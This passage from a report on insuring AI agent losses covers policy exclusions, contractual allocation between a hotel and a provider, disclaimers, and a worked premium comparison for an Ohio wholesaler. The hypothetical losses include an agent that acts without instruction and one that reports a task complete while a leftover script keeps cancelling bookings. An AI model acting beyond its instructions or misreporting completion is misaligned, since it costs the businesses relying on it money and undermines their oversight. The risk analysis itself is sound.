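| It has woken up and acts with no instruction | Hotel, after a fixed contribution from the provider | Hotel's AI liability policy |
| It is supposedly off, but its keys still work | Hotel | Hotel's AI liability policy |

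The third step shows that this table isn't good enough yet. E&O policies mainly cover clients' financial losses, but the flat's owner is not the provider's client and has suffered property damage. The insurer CFC's *What does autonomous AI change for insurance* (2026) makes a similar point about professional liability, where claims have usually come from customers but an agent can harm unrelated people. The provider's general liability policy covers property damage, but it may contain the CG 40 47 exclusion. Its cyber policy may pay only if there was a security failure, so the provider could have all three policies and still have no cover for the flood.

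It would have to get the insurer to remove the AI exclusion or buy a policy that expressly covers the damage. Armilla AI lists property damage by AI agents among the things it covers.

The provider's promise to the hotel may also be uninsured. Some E&O policies exclude liability that a company took on by contract and would not otherwise have had. Armilla AI, on a sales page, advises companies to ask whether this exclusion leaves their promises to customers uninsured. Armilla has a product to sell, but the question matters here because the whole table depends on the provider's promise. If the exclusion applies, the hotel can recover only what the provider can pay from its own funds.

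Definitions need the same check. In a guide for risk managers, Chubb asks whether an AI's error falls within "professional services", and whether its output counts as an "instruction" under a crime policy. If the agent tells the hotel's bank to pay a fraudster, whether the crime policy pays could depend on the definition of "instruction".

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, because three companies supply over 80 percent of the market and one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. The exclusion makes sense for an insurer worried about going bankrupt, but it could remove most of what the hotel wanted to insure, since many of an agent's mistakes come from the model. It is also particularly hard to apply because, as Trout and colleagues concede, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a bad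 configuration without proper logs. A hotel that accepts this exclusion should at least make the insurer prove that the model was at fault.

The fallback in the fourth step should name the party that bears the loss rather than a method of reaching agreement. If nobody can tell which state the agent was in, the loss could go to whoever had agreed to keep the missing record. If nobody had agreed to keep it, the hotel could bear the loss, because it chose to run the agent and can buy insurance.

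It matters which insurer pays first because each can have a good reason to wait for the other. California's ride-hailing law guards against this with its rules on denied and lapsed cover. The hotel's contract could require the hotel's insurer to pay a valid claim from the flat's owner within 30 days. If the table assigns the loss to the provider, the insurer would then recover the £12,000 from the provider.

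The insurer has to agree to this in the policy, since the hotel's contract can't bind it. It may object that it would be lending money to a provider that might go bankrupt before repaying. Capping what it pays first at, say, £50,000 per claim would reduce that risk and still cover the flat. The hotel must also keep its right to claim against the provider, because its insurer normally uses that right to recover what it has paid.

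The paired policies from Chaucer and Armilla AI assign each harm in a mixed loss to one policy, which should shorten disputes over which policy pays. The announcement doesn't name an insurer to pay in full until the allocation is settled, so a buyer should ask for one to be named.

### Outsiders and disclaimers

The hotel's table binds only the hotel and the provider, so it can't stop the flat's owner from suing either of them. Under English law, the two companies can choose to give her a right to enforce the provider's promise by writing that right into their contract.

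A disclaimer is more effective against someone who has accepted it. Suppose a freelance designer pays £20 a month for an agent, and the agent sends £3,000 to the wrong supplier, who disappears with the money. The provider's terms limit its liability to the last twelve months' fees, or £240. If the limit is valid, the designer loses the other £2,760.

Terms can also make a user pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose a designer's agent publishes something false about a rival, who wins £8,000 from the provider. The disclaimer doesn't affect the rival's claim, because the rival never accepted it. But if the terms require users to reimburse the provider for such claims, the designer owes the provider £8,000. Consumer law may strike out unfair terms like these, though business users usually have less protection.

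Businesses that deploy agents find it harder to pass losses on to their own customers. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* recounts *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a tribunal ordered the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. A small business can therefore be responsible to customers for what its agent tells them but unable to recover its losses from the company that built the agent. That company may also blame the business for giving the agent too much access, a dispute that Rosanes describes.

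Morgan Lewis recommends comparing each promise to reimburse with each party's control over credentials, configuration, monitoring and incident response. By that standard, the designer might reasonably bear losses caused by a vague instruction or a payment limit she set too high. But she has little control over how the agent checks a supplier's bank details, and a term that makes her bear losses from a faulty check gives the provider no reason to improve it.

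### Four losses under different boundaries

Suppose a furniture wholesaler in Ohio puts an agent in charge of orders and deliveries, and four things go wrong in one year:

- During setup, before anyone has given it a task, the agent overwrites a price list. The wholesaler has to honour the wrong prices and loses $15,000.
- A manager tells the agent to reroute 400 deliveries, and it sends some of them to a closed warehouse. This costs $60,000.
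- After the agent reports that the rerouting is complete, a script it left running keeps cancelling van bookings, which costs $40,000.
- One night the provider's default schedule wakes the agent, which orders timber that nobody wanted and the wholesaler can't return. This costs $120,000.

The total is $235,000. Suppose an insurer covers the agent's mistakes but offers a choice of task boundaries. Under the later-of rule, a task ends once the manager has accepted the result and the last process has stopped.

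In Trout and colleagues' schematic formula for the premium, the insurer multiplies the size of a loss by its probability and the amount of use, adjusts for the system, the sector and the risk of many claims at once, and divides by one minus its profit margin. Suppose the margin is 20 percent, no adjustments apply, and the yearly chance of each loss is 10 percent for setup, 20 percent for the task, 10 percent for the leftover script and 5 percent for the overnight run. Cover for the task alone then has an expected payout of 20 percent of $60,000, or $12,000, and a premium of $12,000 ÷ 0.8 = $15,000.

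| Period covered | Pays for the four losses | Wholesaler bears | Expected payout in a year | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to completion message | $60,000 | $175,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| Instruction to later-of end | $100,000 | $135,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Credential grant to revocation | $235,000 | $0 | $23,500 | $29,375 |
| The same, with losses outside the task capped at $50,000 each | $165,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |

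The four losses would rarely all happen in the same year. If they are independent, the chance is one in 10,000. The wholesaler should worry more about the overnight order alone, which has a one-in-twenty chance of costing it $120,000 under either of the first two policies.

The cheapest policy leaves the wholesaler with every loss outside the task, so the wholesaler has a strong reason to turn off unneeded schedules and look for scripts that are still running, though it may not know where to look. If the provider's promise to the wholesaler also ends with the completion message, and that message comes too early, neither the insurer nor the provider will pay for the losses that follow.

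The later-of policy costs $5,000 more and covers the script. In return, the insurer would probably want a long stop and a list of running processes with each completion message.

Insuring an agent from the time its access is granted until it is revoked prevents nearly all disputes about when a task ended. It also removes much of the wholesaler's incentive to cancel old keys or restrict overnight runs. Zhu thinks insurers should price in this moral hazard. The insurer could require keys to expire every month unless someone renews them, and charge more for an agent that can spend money than for one that can only read.

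The capped version is probably the best choice for the wholesaler. For $5,000 more than the later-of policy, it adds cover for the setup loss and $50,000 of the overnight loss. The task boundary then matters only for the timber order, because the setup and script losses are below the cap and the insurer pays them in full whether or not they fell inside the task. The wholesaler could remove most of the remaining risk by blocking the agent from spending more than $50,000 overnight without approval.

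Insurers can reward that kind of precaution with lower premiums. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. A discount that large would reduce the price of cover from grant to revocation to $17,625, less than the undiscounted later-of policy. Fortune (2025) reports that Rune Kvist of AIUC compared such discounts to cheaper car insurance for vehicles with airbags. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs has bought AIUC's certificate and says it is the first to get insurance based on it. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up that plans to go further by monitoring a customer's agents, blocking dangerous actions and insuring the remaining risk.

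Such discounts make sense only if the precautions reduce losses, and there is little claims data to test that. Li adds that agents leave sparse audit trails and don't behave the same way each time, which makes the probabilities hard to estimate. The cap also reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If the chance of a bad overnight run turned out to be 15 percent rather than 5, the correct premium would rise by $15,000 to $44,375 without the cap, but by $6,250 to $31,250 with it. An insurer that is unsure what agents do overnight therefore has less risk of badly underpricing the capped policy.
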